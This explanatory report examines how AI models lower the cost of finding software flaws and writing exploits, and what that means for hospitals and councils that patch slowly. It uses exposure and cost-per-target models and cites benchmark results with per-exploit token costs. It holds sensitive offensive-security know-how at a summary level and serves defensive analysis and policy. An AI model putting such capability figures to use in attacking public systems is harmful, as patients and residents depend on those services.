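# AI-assisted hacking and the capacity of public services to defend themselves

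## How software flaws are exploited and patched, and who protects public services

AI-assisted hacking is the use of artificial intelligence models to break into computer systems, mainly by finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. The same models help the people who repair software. Public bodies here include hospitals, police forces, local and state governments and similar providers of public services, whoever owns them. They write little of the software they run, and they have to install other people's repairs on machines while patients and residents are depending on them.

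When the maker of a widely used server program publishes a fix, anyone can download it. By comparing the new version with the old one, a skilled person can work out which mistake the fix removes and how to attack machines that still lack it. Meanwhile, the IT staff of a small hospital that runs the program have to notice the announcement, find the affected machines, test the fix, agree with the wards on a time when the system can go down, and install it. The hospital's risk depends partly on which side finishes first and how much time and money each needs.

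Exploiting a flaw also used to be slow. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. In the study's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, produced a working attack program for Windows in hours for about $2,000. For the hospital, patching takes staff time and interrupts service. The nearest general figure for its patching speed comes from the yearly report on data breaches by the US telecoms company Verizon. The median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

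The gap between the hours it takes to write a working attack program and the 43 days it takes to patch does not by itself show that defenders are too slow, because the two figures measure different things. Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker with a working program must still find targets, deliver the program and avoid detection. The 43 days is a median across a broad pool of organisations, and a small hospital may be faster or slower.

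### Flaws, exploits and the patch gap

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its settings that lets someone do something they should not be able to do, such as log in remotely without a valid password. An exploit is a working program or procedure that uses a vulnerability, such as a script that gets past that login page every time. A single flaw often gives an attacker little control, so attackers combine several vulnerabilities or steps into an exploit chain that gives them more. The first might let an outsider use a clerk's account on one machine, and the second might give that account administrator rights.

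A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch yet, because the software's maker does not know of it or has not fixed it. For example, if a mail server's maker first hears of a flaw from a customer whose mail thieves have copied, the flaw was a zero-day when the thieves used it. Zero-days used to be expensive. In *Common cyber attacks* (2016), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put their market price at hundreds of thousands of pounds, and observed that once a zero-day becomes public, reusable attacks soon follow and the flaw becomes a commodity.

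An N-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker has disclosed and patched but that remains open wherever nobody has installed the patch. WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in 2017, used one 59 days after Microsoft had published the fix. Time to exploit is a different measure. It runs from a vulnerability's disclosure or patch to its first known use in any attack, and it is negative if the attack came first. A flaw patched on 1 May and first used by attackers on 11 May has a time to exploit of ten days, even if the attack that makes the news comes a month later.

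The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and an organisation installing it. A council that installs on 30 March a fix published on 1 March has a patch gap of 29 days. Part of the gap can be outside the organisation's control. Xiao and colleagues found that security fixes for the Firefox browser were visible in its public source code for a median of 19 days before users received the version containing them. Firefox is quick by industry standards. On Windows, Microsoft's automated patching service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in a fleet, and forces a restart only on day 11.

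Remediation means removing a vulnerability from systems in use by patching them, changing their settings or replacing them. A clinic that retires an old file server because its flaw will never be patched has remediated that flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, so these are the most urgent to fix. Help Net Security reports that the roughly 13,000 organisations in Verizon's data had fully remediated only 26% of them, down from 38% a year earlier. Verizon attributes the drop to an increase in flaws, both on that list and in general, and says that choosing among them became harder.

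A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, as Claude Mythos Preview was in June 2026. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. Asked why a program crashes, an agent might read the code, run it, study the error and try again until it finds the cause. Models read and write text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Developers charge by the token, so the cost of producing an exploit now appears on a bill, and an agent that reads a long program five times costs roughly five times as much as one that reads it once. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models, is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify outside its developer's control. A developer that discovers criminals using its hosted model can close their accounts, but it cannot stop them from using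 a copy they have downloaded.

### From entry to effect

An intrusion has three broad stages. The attacker gets into one machine, spreads to others, and then carries out the purpose of the intrusion. The NCSC divides the early part more finely, into surveying the target, reaching a point where a weakness can be exploited, and breaching the target. It says an administrator's account is the most valuable thing to gain after entry, because it gives access to other systems and lets the intruder look around with legitimate rights.

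Most criminals attack for money, by stealing data, using ransomware or both. Ransomware scrambles an organisation's files so that the attackers can demand payment for restoring them. It was involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data, though 69% of the victims did not pay. Some groups now also attack the means of recovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated during 2025, describes ransomware crews deleting backups and disabling the systems that manage accounts and virtual machines, which forces victims to pay or rebuild.

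A group that specialises in breaking into systems may pass its access to a second group, which does the damage. Kutscher gives the median time for this hand-off as 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. An IT team that used to have a working day to act on a minor alert may now have no time.

Attackers can get in by exploiting a software flaw, logging in with stolen passwords, or phishing, which means tricking someone by email, text message or telephone into handing over access. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, putting flaws ahead of stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years. Passwords had fallen to 13%, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). Mandiant's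 investigators found a similar share for exploits, 32%, followed by voice phishing at 11%, access left over from an earlier compromise at 10% and email phishing at 6%; SecurityWeek adds stolen passwords at 9%.

Roughly two thirds of intrusions did not begin with a software flaw, so even perfect patching would leave a hospital open to phone calls that trick its staff. Verizon's announcement ties the rise of exploits to AI, but its data cover November 2024 to October 2025. AI-assisted hunting for flaws had not yet taken off then, as Help Net Security points out, and slow patching was already a problem.

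### One skill, two uses

Finding a software flaw takes the same skill whether the finder means to fix it or exploit it, so people in the field call such abilities dual-use. This predates AI. In 2016 the NCSC described how attackers used scanning tools made for professional testers. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, calls the cyber capabilities of AI models "inherently dual-use". An agent that can find zero-days in critical software helps defenders but is dangerous when attackers use it.

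An attacker needs only one flaw that works against one target, however, while a defender who finds a flaw needs the maker to write a fix and every organisation that runs the software to install it. *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance from New Zealand's cyber security agency, the NCSC, therefore treats discovery as one part of a longer process, in which staff also have to weed out false alarms, set priorities and deal with root causes. One answer to the imbalance is to give chosen defenders early access to a capable model, either before the general public gets it or with fewer limits, so that a browser maker, for example, can search its own code first.

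When defenders find more flaws, organisations have more patches to install. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (May 2026), Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told organisations to expect a wave of patches. He blamed technical debt, the backlog of problems that builds up when organisations put short-term gains ahead of resilient products, which he said skilled people with AI can now exploit at scale. Each patch protects those who install it but also reveals where the flaw was. If well-meaning researchers find more flaws, a public body that already struggles to keep up could be left with more that are publicly known but unpatched, at least for a time.

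### The work of a public body's IT team

The IT staff of a hospital or council keep its systems running and manage accounts, backups and repairs. In a small organisation, a few people may do all of this. Patching alone is a long job. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, begins with an inventory, because staff can't patch a program they don't know they have. They then have to follow announcements of new flaws, judge the risk, schedule the work, obtain the patch, check that it is genuine, and test it. After installing it, they often have to restart the machine, and they must confirm that the patch took effect and keep watching in case someone removes it or restores an old version from a backup.

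Testing a patch before installing it reduces the risk that it will break something, but gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw. Testing also takes staff time and can still miss problems. Souppaya and Scarfone think many managers weigh these risks badly because they regard an outage from patching as harm the organisation does to itself and an outage from an attack as harm by a third party. They argue that outages from patching are largely controllable. That is a fair point about most office computers. It has less force on a hospital ward, where a failed update at the wrong hour can delay care, although an attack can delay it for much longer.

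Routine patches also pile up because they are not urgent and staff postpone them. In an emergency, the team may have to install all the patches it skipped before it can install the urgent one.

Normally only the software's maker can supply a patch, which may take days or months, or never come if the maker has ended support. For some equipment that affects human safety, the manufacturer requires customers to wait until it has tested and certified an update, and a hospital that installs the update sooner may void its warranty. Xiao and colleagues count medical devices among the systems that N-days have historically hurt most, because many have fixed maintenance windows or firmware that only the vendor can change. In such cases, the team can only switch off the vulnerable feature, isolate the device from the rest of the network, or accept the risk.

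Public services also rely on outside contractors, which may host a council's payroll or maintain a police force's records system. A weakness in a contractor's security exposes its customers too. Third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's latest data, a share that rose 60% in a year. Relying on an outside team can also improve security. Under shared services, one central team does work such as monitoring or patching for many organisations, as when a state office patches its counties' servers.

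Hospitals also have a security problem that more staff would not solve, because their controls cannot be allowed to delay urgent care. Interviewed in *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it* (Zorz, 2026), Davy Preuveneers of the Belgian university KU Leuven compared hospitals with banks, which also hold sensitive data and run critical services on old systems. A bank can make its customers wait or confirm a payment twice, but a hospital cannot lock a doctor out of a record while a life is at stake. Ward computers therefore stay logged in for a whole shift, and hospitals grant emergency access first and check it afterwards. Preuveneers says people do this not merely out of carelessness but because they work around controls that get in their way, and that security holds up in a hospital when it is built into the work. *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis*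 (Geller, 2026) lists wider causes, including failures of regulation, tight funding and the consolidation of the industry.

### The official warning

On 22 June 2026, the leaders of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) signed a statement titled *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expect frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and write that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They think AI lowers the barriers for attackers and shortens the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation. They also expect that defenders who use AI will find flaws earlier and respond faster.

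The signatories advise connecting fewer systems to the internet, patching faster, dealing with unsupported equipment, tightening control over who can log in to what, and rehearsing for a breach on the assumption that one will happen. They concede that none of this is new. They offer no figures, and they address boards and executives in terms of market confidence and investors. A hospital's board can agree with all of this advice and still lack the staff to install patches or a manufacturer willing to certify updates sooner.

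As of December 2026, the strongest models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind.

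## What economic reasoning predicts when exploits become cheaper

Cheaper exploits can hurt a hospital or council in two ways. They appear sooner, so attackers have longer to use a known flaw before the organisation fixes it. They also make it profitable to attack organisations that criminals used to ignore. Two short formulas describe these effects. Most of the disagreement is about what defenders gain from cheaper exploits, and whether those gains reach organisations with few IT staff.

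### Days of exposure

Counting from the day a fix becomes public, an organisation is exposed from the day a working exploit exists until the day it installs the fix:

days exposed = installation day − day the exploit exists (or zero, if the result is negative)

Suppose exploits appear 30 days after a fix is released. A council that patches in 45 days is exposed for 15 days, and one that patches in 7 days is not exposed at all. If exploits appear after one day, the first council is exposed for 44 days and the second for 6. The table adds a very slow patcher and a zero-day that attackers had ten days before the fix. All the numbers are invented.

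| Fix installed on | Exploit exists on day 30 | Exploit exists on day 1 | Exploit exists 10 days before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 7 | 0 days | 6 days | 17 days |
| Day 45 | 15 days | 44 days | 55 days |
| Day 200 | 170 days | 199 days | 210 days |

When the time needed to build an exploit falls from 30 days to one, slow patchers gain the most exposure, but never more than 29 days. That nearly triples exposure for an organisation that patches on day 45 and increases it by 17% for one that patches on day 200. Quick patchers go from safe to exposed. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, conclude that organisations with weak security now need to do more than catch up with today's best defenders. Once exploits take a day, faster models can add only one more day of exposure to an N-day. After that, organisations can reduce their exposure only by installing patches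 sooner.

The formula treats every exposed day as equally dangerous, which is doubtful. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the number of attackers interested in an unpatched flaw can grow for as long as the flaw stays open. If it does, day 40 is more dangerous than day 2. In a variant of the model, attackers eventually lose interest, which makes the late days safer.

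An organisation also rarely patches all its systems on the same day. Murphy and Stone retell the case of Equifax, an American credit reporting company. Its staff learned of a critical flaw in March 2017 and finished patching within days, but they missed one old web application, which left the company exposed. The attack began on 13 May, 68 days after the flaw was announced.

### Cost per target

An attacker's cost for each target is

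cost per target = F/N + v

where F is the cost of making the exploit, N the number of targets and v the cost of each attack, including entry, delivery and extortion. The formula rearranges a simple model from Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, in which an attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. A criminal who wants money attacks when the average takings per target exceed F/N + v.

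Suppose an exploit costs $100,000, each attack costs $3,000 and the average target yields $5,000. If 10,000 organisations run the software, the cost per target is $3,010 and the attack pays. If only 20 councils run it, the cost per target is $8,000 and the attacker loses money. If the exploit's cost falls to $2,000, the cost per target barely changes for the widely used software but drops to $3,100 for the councils' software, so the 20 councils become worth attacking. Cheap exploits should therefore matter most for specialised programs with few customers, such as a council's planning system. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about the old economics, in which an exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably much cheaper than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI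 Agents to Hack*, expect attackers to reach barely maintained devices and niche web services too, and to move from them into more sensitive systems.

This reasoning grew out of earlier attempts to explain why so many badly protected people come to no harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that mass attacks have to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but learning a million dogs' names costs far more than the information is worth. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims from those that take effort for each victim, which have a high v in the formula.

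A lower F does not change v. In the example, attacking a clinic that would yield only $2,500 stays unprofitable even if the exploit is free, because the attack itself costs $3,000. Small public bodies would keep much of their protection if v stayed the same, but that is the weakest assumption in the argument. Carlini and colleagues had language models search half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company, as a criminal might after a break-in. The models found over 600 passwords with more than 95% precision, while a conventional tool found slightly more than 300 with just under 70% precision. The models cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the tool, but even $100 is less than a dollar per employee, at 2025 prices. Murphy and Stone add that agents can replace people at many steps of an attack and make culprits harder to identify, which lowers the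 risk of arrest. If v falls, small bodies lose protection even where they use the most common software, for which F/N was already close to zero.

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, point out that using stolen passwords, exploiting known flaws and deceiving staff can all be cheaper than making a new exploit. If a $500 password opens the same council's network, a fall in F does not change the attacker's cheapest route. The formula therefore overstates the effect on the worst-defended organisations, which were already cheap to enter. A bill for tokens is also not a direct measure of F. In 2024 one broker reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone zero-day, and Pesoli and colleagues stress that such prices buy an exclusive, working capability, which is worth far more than a list of suspected bugs.

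### Do defenders gain in the long run?

*Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) summarises Slayton's 2016 article on measuring the balance between attack and defence. She compares the attacker's benefit minus cost with the defender's, and argues that this comparison makes sense only for a particular operation between particular adversaries. Her main case is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment, which probably cost the attackers more than the defenders and set the programme back by less than three months. The main expense was learning how the machinery worked.

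Stuxnet offers hospitals little reassurance, because a ransomware gang can delay treatment without understanding how a ventilator works. Slayton's other finding is more relevant to public bodies. She attributes most of the attackers' apparent advantage to their simpler goals and to poor management by defenders, so she would expect attackers to do well against a council with no routine for scanning and updating its systems. Healey (2021), in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, argues that attackers have had the advantage across the internet as a whole for decades. Both can be right, since a well-run bank may defeat its attackers even if the average organisation does not.

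What happens when both sides get better at once? Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled a search for flaws in one system. If the system has V flaws, the attacker's effort is enough to find A of them and the defender's effort is enough to find D, then the attacker can expect to hold

zero-days = A × (V − D)/V

as long as neither side's effort exceeds V. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker expects 1.6 zero-days when each side finds two flaws, 2.5 when each finds five, 1.6 again at eight and none at ten. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, which suits the attacker. Later the defender has found nearly everything. Better tools on both sides therefore favour attackers up to a point and defenders beyond it. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, expect much the same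 order: a short-term gain for attackers, and perhaps wider access to defence in the long run.

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that the number of flaws found rises in proportion to effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic pattern holds when they allow for related discoveries and diminishing returns. Defenders do better if the two sides tend to find the same flaws, which may well happen when both use similar AI tools. Before such tools existed, the overlap was small. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports that a model by the security researcher Katie Moussouris put it at 9% for young software and 0.8% for mature software, so a fix seldom removed a flaw that attackers had already found. The assumption about new flaws matters more, because defenders win only if they find most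 flaws faster than programmers add them, and AI is also helping people write more software.

Optimists about defence point to three advantages that the equal-effort example leaves out. The first is access to the source code. Software makers have this access, but anyone can read the code of open-source programs, and Happe and colleagues note that language models can now reconstruct readable code from finished programs. A hospital usually has no source code for the software it buys.

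Defenders may also get the best models first, as chosen software makers did with Claude Mythos Preview. That head start lasts only months, until open-weight models follow, and it covers only the defenders the developer selects. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) objects that a private company was deciding alone which infrastructure to defend first. If the company misses a flaw in hospital software, people who had no say in that decision suffer the consequences.

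The third and strongest advantage is that one fix can remove a flaw from every copy of a program, while an attacker has to break into victims one at a time. But a fix helps only those who install it, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out installation. They treat everyone with an interest in patching as a single defender, and a flaw stops being a zero-day once that defender finds it. It then becomes an N-day, which attackers can still use against a hospital that hasn't installed the fix. The software industry as a whole can therefore become safer while organizations that patch slowly become less safe, at least until software makers have fixed their old flaws.

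Pesoli and colleagues reach a related conclusion by adding up the costs of generating suspected flaws, checking them, proving that they matter, and preparing, reviewing and shipping fixes. Models make the first step very cheap. Suppose a model reports 1,000 suspected flaws, 200 of them real, and an engineer paid $100 an hour needs an hour to check each report. Checking then costs $500 per real flaw, even if the model's own work is free. Maintainers' time becomes the scarce resource. The total doesn't include the customer's work of testing and installing the fix. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* likewise treats finding flaws and patching them as separate bottlenecks, both of which AI has to relieve for defenders to stay ahead.

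### The security poverty line

The long-run argument depends on defenders being able to respond. Murphy and Stone think many cannot or will not. Organisations they call "trailing-edge" rely on old software, have too few security staff and install patches late. Until now this could be a reasonable risk, because skilled attackers were scarce and most small organisations escaped notice. Murphy and Stone expect cheaper attacks to end that protection, and many organisations to raise their spending only after serious damage. If they all start hiring at once, they will compete for the same few specialists, and councils on public-sector pay will struggle to recruit them.

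Some organisations could not protect themselves even if they saw the attack coming. Wendy Nather, who once ran security for the Texas Education Agency, coined the term "security poverty line" while at the analyst firm 451 Research. Sophos, a security company, describes it as the line below which an organisation cannot be effectively secured. In Nather's account, an organisation can fall below it for lack of money, expertise, capability or influence. Capability means being able to put a control in place at all, and her example is that you cannot secure a network you do not run. Jisc, the British education technology body, summarises her idea of influence as the ability to get past obstacles that others put in the way. A hospital waiting for a manufacturer to certify an update lacks influence, even if it has a large budget.

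Cheaper AI tools ease the shortage of money and part of the shortage of expertise, but they do little for a police force whose contractor controls its servers. Nather's account therefore predicts that the gap between strong and weak organisations will widen as tools improve, even if the tools are free. Murphy and Stone's review of the benefits to defenders supports this prediction. AI could help more by keeping inventories than by writing fixes, because vendors were already fixing 96.9% of the flaws reported by Google's Project Zero team within its 90-day deadline or one extension. An AI inventory tool might have found Equifax's forgotten server, but each organisation has to fit such a tool to its own mix of systems. Weak organisations can much more easily use improvements that arrive in an ordinary software update.

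The line is a metaphor, and nobody has defined the budget or staffing at which an organisation crosses it. An organisation can also have enough money but too little influence. The idea still explains why advice to patch faster may change nothing for organisations below the line. Jisc notes that most guidance and tools suit those above it. The idea also gives richer organisations a reason to pay for the security of poorer ones, since they may depend on them without knowing it.

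### Who spends more tokens

In April 2026 a cruder prediction became popular. Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, argued that defenders must spend more tokens finding a system's flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them. He took the idea from a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos Preview attacked a simulated company network at about $12,500 per attempt and kept making progress as its token budget grew. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* reports that the best models in July still kept making progress with larger budgets.

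The test supports only half of Breunig's rule. It measured how far a model got in attacking a fixed network, not how many flaws a defender could remove for the same money. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, disputed the comparison with proof of work, the cryptocurrency mechanism in which more computing eventually wins. He argued that a program has a limited number of meaningful paths to explore, and that a weak model will never understand some bugs however many times it is run. On this view, the side with better models and earlier access to them wins.

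In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, the outcome depends on how thoroughly the defender has searched as well as on who spent more. With ten flaws, as before, a defender who finds two while the attacker finds one has spent twice as much, but the attacker can still expect an average of 0.8 zero-days. If the defender finds all ten, an attacker with a hundred times the budget gets none.

Breunig's most useful point for public bodies is that companies that depend on the same open-source library can pool their spending to secure it. Willison (2026) observes that all the library's users share the benefit. Breunig concedes that attackers will also spend more on popular libraries, because these are worth more to them. Still, a small council gets protection it could not have bought alone. But a council can neither read nor change the code of most of its software, so it cannot pay to secure that software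 itself and depends on what the maker spends.

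## Laboratory tests: the cost of finding flaws and writing exploits

The best evidence on F, the cost of making an exploit, comes from laboratories, because criminals do not publish what they spend. Researchers give a model a flawed program, let it work for some hours, test what it produces, and add up the cost of the tokens.

Researchers can measure the cost of a test in three ways. The cost per attempt is the total cost divided by the number of runs. The cost per success is the total cost, including failed runs, divided by the number of working exploits. The cost per usable attack is the same total divided by the number of exploits that still work on a normally protected machine and gain the attacker something. If 100 runs cost $3,000 and produce ten working exploits, two of them usable, the cost is $30 per attempt, $300 per success and $1,500 per usable attack.

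Until recently, models failed too often for such cost figures to mean much. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, mentions an early experiment from 2024 in which a planning agent with specialist helpers did 4.3 times as well as a single agent on 14 real zero-days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*, 93% of the models that the security firm Forescout tested in 2025 failed its exploit-writing tasks. Half of the 50 models it tested in 2026 succeeded.

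### From patch to exploit

Xiao and colleagues asked how quickly a model can turn a published fix into an exploit for machines that still lack the fix. They began with Firefox, which is open source, and chose 18 security patches from the versions released in February and March 2026. Six Anthropic models each got three attempts at every patch. A model first had to show that it had found the flaw by crashing the old version but not the fixed one. It then had to demonstrate a working exploit by reading a secret it should not have been able to access, again only on the old version.

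Claude Mythos Preview produced crashes for 14 of the 18 patches and built eight working exploits. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest publicly available model in the test, produced 11 crashes but only two exploits. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one exploit each, and the other two models built none. Mythos Preview was also more dependable, which means an attacker using it would pay for fewer failed attempts. When the researchers ran 50 attempts per patch, it produced a crash every time for seven of the patches, while Opus 4.8 did so for only one.

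The Windows test was harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code. It used 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, all from January and February 2026, after every tested model's training data ended. Success meant giving an ordinary user's account full control of the machine. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws within six hours for about $2,200, or roughly $120 per flaw. It then produced eight full exploit chains for $15,700, about $2,000 each. The slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Opus 4.8 triggered 15 flaws, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 triggered 13 each, but none of the three completed a chain. With three attempts at each of the 21 flaws, an attempt cost about $250 if the $15,700 covers all 63.

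An attacker must already have an account on the machine to use any of these flaws. A ransomware crew that has tricked a nurse out of a password could use one to take over the ward's computer, but not to break into it from outside.

IT teams short of time can use Microsoft's ratings of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw to help decide which patches to install first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, and gained full control through one rated "Exploitation Unlikely". Xiao and colleagues think the ratings are based on the assumption that attackers are human, and may have to change. A council that postpones patches with low ratings is relying on the same assumption.

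The study doesn't measure how much faster the model is than a person, because nobody gave the same 39 patches to human experts. For comparison, Xiao and colleagues cite the 59 days before WannaCry, Mandiant's finding that most exploits took a month or more, and Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw for which a public exploit appeared after about two weeks. The model's hours are working time, whereas these are calendar times, which include days when nobody was working on the exploit and, in WannaCry's case, the time criminals took to launch an attack.

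The saving in money may be smaller than the saving in time. An expert paid $100 an hour would cost $8,000 for two working weeks, about four times the model's $2,000. But few people can do this work, while a customer with enough money can run many copies of a model at once.

### Searching for unknown flaws

A zero-day has no patch to show where the flaw is. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes a month of searching for such flaws, mostly in open-source software. The researchers chose programs they considered important rather than using a fixed sample. They asked the model to find a flaw and had a second copy of the model check the report.

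A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system common in firewalls and routers, cost under $20,000, or less than $20 per run on average. They produced several dozen findings, the most serious of which was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an outsider crash machines over the network. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but the researchers warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. If "several dozen" means 40, the average cost per finding was under $500. The cost of finding the most serious flaw depends on how much of the $20,000 is attributed to it.

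A flaw can also be hard to exploit once found. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a program that handles video for many online services, cost about $10,000 and uncovered a 16-year-old flaw that Carlini, Cheng and colleagues think would be hard to exploit. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had found many flaws that an outsider could trigger, but no working way to break in from outside. It did find and exploit a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, with no help after the initial request. That flaw gave an outsider complete control of a server without a password.

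The same researchers repeated an older test on known Firefox flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. They also asked Mythos Preview to choose promising candidates from 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One exploit, which chained several flaws together, took less than a day and cost under $2,000, close to the later Windows average.

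When a model finds flaws cheaply, people still have a lot of checking to do. Anthropic hired security contractors to validate the most serious flaw reports before passing them on. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 cases reviewed. Yet when Anthropic's report appeared, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws found. The $20,000 figure for OpenBSD excludes the contractors' and maintainers' time, which supports Pesoli and colleagues' argument that human work becomes the scarce resource.

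### What normal protections do to the price

Modern operating systems and browsers have general defences that make many flaws hard to exploit. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of these defences on a larger sample than Anthropic's. Its benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, contains 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model receives a description and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to write an exploit. It succeeds only if it gains forbidden access through the assigned flaw.

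With the defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. The researchers then repeated only the successful tasks with standard defences on. Each cost per success in the table is the average cost of an attempt multiplied by 898 and divided by the number of successes.

| Model | Cost per attempt | Exploits, defences off | Cost per success | Exploits, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
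| Claude Mythos Preview | not published | 157 | not known | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | $34.55 | 120 | $259 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | $25.43 | 54 | $423 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $21.76 | 15 | $1,303 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $9.02 | 12 | $675 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $3.40 | 7 | $436 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | $6.39 | 4 | $1,435 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 cost the most per attempt but the least per successful exploit. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, cost about a fifth as much per attempt but failed so often that each exploit cost more than five times as much. GPT-5.5's successful runs cost $23 on average, which excludes the cost of 778 failures.

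The defences stopped 83% of GPT-5.5's exploits but only 71% of those written by Mythos Preview, the stronger model. This raised GPT-5.5's cost per exploit from $259 to about $1,480, not counting the cost of the second round. The benchmark understates the danger in one respect. GPT-5.5 gained forbidden access on 210 tasks but got no credit for 90 of them because it used a flaw other than the assigned one, even though that access would be just as useful to an attacker.

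A second academic test, published in November, also concerns patches. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) took 100 real flaws from 53 open-source projects and gave models only the old and new versions of the finished program, without source code or a description. GPT-5.6 triggered the flaw in 88 cases and built a working exploit in 20, at $28 per attempt, or $141 per working exploit. Claude Opus 5 triggered 85 and exploited six, at $15 per attempt, or $248 per working exploit. The Chinese model Kimi K3 triggered 64 and exploited none, at $38 per attempt.

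The researchers rebuilt the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited, this time with common protections switched on, and the model exploited only two of them. An exploit that gets past the protections therefore cost about $1,400, again not counting the second round. The researchers caution that chance and technical failures account for some of the drop.

They also tested how much a patch helps an attacker. On 20 of the tasks, GPT-5.6 exploited two programs when it had only the old version and five when it also had the fixed one. The sample is small, but in this direct comparison the released fix helped the same model exploit more programs at slightly lower cost.

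Exploits that get past defences cost similar amounts across the tests, about $1,400 and $1,480 in the academic ones and $2,000 for Windows. ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's engine, gives similar figures. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview's runs cost about $36,428 and GPT-5.5's about $3,075. Mythos Preview reached full control on 21 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two, so each fully exploited flaw cost about $1,700 with Mythos Preview and $1,500 with GPT-5.5. These last two prices are rough, since the 21 came from runs with occasional human hints.

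Some of this agreement is luck, because the targets, budgets and models differ and two of the prices are based on only two exploits each. Still, the tests suggest that in 2026 an exploit for well-defended software cost thousands of dollars in tokens, not the tens of dollars that the $50 run on OpenBSD might suggest.

Web applications, such as the online forms residents use to pay a council or book an appointment, appear to be much cheaper to attack. *Mako* (2026) reports that a system attacked 104 benchmark web applications for a total of $479, or about $4.61 for each one solved. Real sites may be better protected than benchmark ones, but the browser and kernel prices are several hundred times higher.

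### Newer models

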